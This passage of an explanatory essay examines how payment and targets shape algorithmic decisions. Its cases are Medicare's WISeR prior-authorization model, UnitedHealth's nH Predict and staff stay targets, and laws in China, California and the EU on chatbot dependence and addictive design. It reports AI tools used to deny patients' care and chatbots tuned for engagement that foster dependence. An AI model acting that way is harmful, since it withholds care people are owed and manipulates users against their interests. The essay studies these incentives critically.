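The break-even penalty only stops the vendor from denying requests that clearly meet the rules. If F is $3,000 and q is 30 per cent, a wrongful denial costs the vendor $550 on average and a correct denial earns it $500. The vendor then earns the most by denying any request with more than a 52 per cent (550/1,050) chance of failing the rules. An insurer that thinks a wrongful denial is much worse than a wrongful approval would want a higher threshold, which requires a larger penalty.

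### Medicare's WISeR model

Medicare is the American government's health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. In its traditional form, it pays doctors for each service and has rarely required approval in advance. *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), a notice from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), announced a six-year test of such approvals, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, starting on 1 January 2026.

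It covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one technology company reviewing requests in each state. The services include epidural steroid injections for pain, electrical nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, also lists treatments for sleep apnoea, incontinence and narrowing of the spine, based on CMS's operational guide. CMS left out emergency and inpatient-only services.

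CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) sets out how the companies earn money. To estimate the savings, CMS counts the requests that a company denied and that never led to a paid claim, and multiplies that number by the average payment for the service in the region over the previous 12 months. It then subtracts what Medicare's existing contractors would probably have denied anyway. If they used to deny 3 per cent of claims, the savings shrink by 3 per cent. The company receives a percentage of the rest.

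The terms limit the most obvious abuses. A company earns only one payment for repeated denials of the same request within 120 days. CMS holds the payment for up to a year if the doctor resubmits, and takes it back if the doctor provides the treatment and wins an appeal. A clinician must review every denial but not every approval, which makes denials more expensive. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like, and according to CMS answers posted by Warren County, New Jersey, the companies pay to process these requests. Doctors whose requests pass at least 90 per cent of the time can become exempt.

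CMS also adjusts payments every year for quality, using audits of decisions, processing times, appeal results and surveys of doctors and patients. It can demand a corrective plan, withhold payment or end a company's participation. The payment terms don't include the company's percentage or the size of the quality adjustment, so outsiders can't calculate whether the adjustment is large enough to remove the gain from wrongful denials. In the invented example, wrongful denials raised the vendor's income from $50,000 to $85,000, so CMS would have to cut the total payment by more than 41 per cent to remove that gain.

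A more basic problem is that the formula counts a request as a saving whether the treatment was useless or the patient needed it and gave up. It also pays nothing when doctors stop requesting poor treatments because the rules are clear, even though this also saves Medicare money.

The government's case starts with the old system's own bad incentive, which is that doctors earn more by providing more services. Skin substitutes are the best example. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites figures from KFF, a health research organisation, showing that their average cost per service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. CMS also points to earlier approval schemes. One contributed to a fall in spending on five kinds of outpatient treatment from $51 million to $35 million per half-year. Another, for ambulance trips, had no adverse effect on emergency visits,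 hospital stays or deaths. These are good reasons to try prior approval, but they don't show that paying reviewers from the savings is safe.

Critics object to that payment method and to the delays. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes an Oklahoma rancher who spent 10 hours on the road for an injection that used to take one trip. Mehmet Oz, who leads CMS, had said the purpose was "not to deny care". In Fu's *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*, doctors in Washington complain of blanket denials and more work for their staff. In Texas, officials estimated that 62 per cent of requests succeeded on the first try, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from the critical newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. That rate alone doesn't show how often care was wrongly denied, because requests could also have failed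 over missing paperwork or because Medicare shouldn't cover the treatment.

Better evidence comes from a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, which HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises. They compared changes in the six states with changes in the rest of the country. In the first six months, visits fell by 15.0 per cent relative to the baseline for epidural steroid injections and by 19.5 per cent for the other covered services. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change for services outside the scheme, so a general fall in doctor visits is an unlikely explanation. The scheme seems to reduce treatment, but Neprash said they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

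The monitoring has found problems. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records and received about 1,800 pages. TechTarget reports that within three months of launch, CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for information or corrective plans over issues such as slow responses and technical failures. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the model to Congress before starting it. Suzan DelBene, a member of Congress from Washington State, has sponsored a bill to roll back the model.

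### Staff targets and nH Predict

Payment can also shape what staff do with a prediction. Many older Americans get Medicare benefits through private insurers, in plans called Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, owns naviHealth, a company that manages care after patients leave the hospital. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with 6 million others in a database to estimate how long she will stay in a nursing home.

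*Finalist* (Ross and Herman, 2023), a collection of articles from the health news site STAT, describes confidential documents that set targets for naviHealth's case managers. In 2022, they were to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the days the tool predicted. In 2023, the target became less than 1 per cent. The target applied to patients' combined days, so if the tool predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days between them. One former case manager said the company fired her partly for missing the target.

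UnitedHealth said naviHealth neither uses the tool to deny care nor gives staff incentives to do so. It said medical directors make the decisions using Medicare's criteria. It also said the target was one of several measures and did not apply to individual patients.

A target for the total still puts pressure on case managers to shorten individual stays. Suppose a case manager has 200 patients in a year, the tool predicts 10 days for each, and the predictions are right on average. If individual stays have a standard deviation of 5 days, the total has a standard deviation of 5 × √200 ≈ 71 days. By chance alone, she would exceed a 3 per cent margin about 20 per cent of the time and a 1 per cent margin about 39 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent sure of meeting the 1 per cent target, she would have to shorten the average stay by about half a day. She would face this pressure even with a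 perfectly calibrated tool, because the target treats the predicted average as a limit.

The predictions also depend on how long earlier patients stayed, and some of those patients left because they couldn't pay. The label therefore reflects both need and access to care, as health costs do.

The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that case managers can approve care, but only physicians can deny it, and they don't rely on the tool to do so. It also says that case managers use the tool to help schedule reviews of whether a stay should continue. Even by the company's account, a prediction can affect when a patient's stay is reviewed.

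No court has decided which side is right. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue, which depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) then settled which documents UnitedHealth must hand over. They include records of the tool's development goals, the savings the company expected from naviHealth, and the evaluation and pay of the staff who recommend care. The company can withhold the tool's data, rules and source code. This division seems sensible for a dispute about objectives, since a bonus plan may reveal more about how staff used a prediction than the code that produced the prediction.

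The order also cites a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The company brought in a new contractor and a new review process at the same time, so this doesn't show that the tool caused the rise. The plaintiffs also claim that patients won more than 90 per cent of appeals, according to Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model*. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower.

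The case has moved slowly, and the plaintiffs do not yet have permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), dated 1 September, moved their deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and let UnitedHealth add a new defence to the plaintiffs' argument that they overpaid for their insurance.

### Rules about dependence and addictive design

A user who spends too long with a chatbot has no decision to appeal, unlike a patient who receives a denial. Several governments have therefore tried to regulate what companies design their products to do.

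China's measures on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 prohibited providers from adopting as a design goal the replacement of social contact, control of users' psychology or inducement of dependence. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. An inspector can check the reminder by using the product for two hours, but a forbidden goal is much harder to prove, because a company can train a chatbot on session length or ratings, describe its goal as satisfaction, and still make people dependent.

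California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for conversations about suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

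The remaining requirements are easier to enforce, since anyone can check whether a notice appears, but a company can comply without changing its reward. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a companion bill, AB 1064, that came closer to regulating the reward itself. It would have restricted children's access to chatbots that could foreseeably put validation ahead of accuracy or engagement ahead of safety. Newsom objected that the bill was broad enough to keep minors from using such products altogether.

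European law relies more on a system's effects. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour in a way that causes significant harm, so a regulator doesn't always have to prove intent. The Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks of their design, and it lets the European Commission demand explanations of their algorithms.

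In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act. It cited infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, and said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. TikTok rejected the finding. A preliminary finding carries no fine, but a final decision can impose one of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Commission also planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in late 2026 that would cover addictive design, among other things.

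There is little evidence that these rules change behaviour. California's operators don't have to file their first annual reports until July 2027, and those reports will count referrals to crisis services, which are a poor measure of dependence. Reminders may also have no effect if people dismiss them, so a regulator would need to compare use with and without them.

Regulators could learn more about what a company is optimising from its choices between versions of a product. Suppose they obtain records of 20 releases, and for each one the company chose between a version that kept people on the app longer and a version that drew fewer complaints or regrets. If the company had no preference, the chance of its picking the more engaging version at least 19 times would be 21 in 2²⁰, or about 1 in 50,000. Such a record would be strong evidence that the company was optimising for engagement, regardless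 of its policy documents. Regulators could only do this if a law required companies to keep test results for rejected versions as well as released ones.
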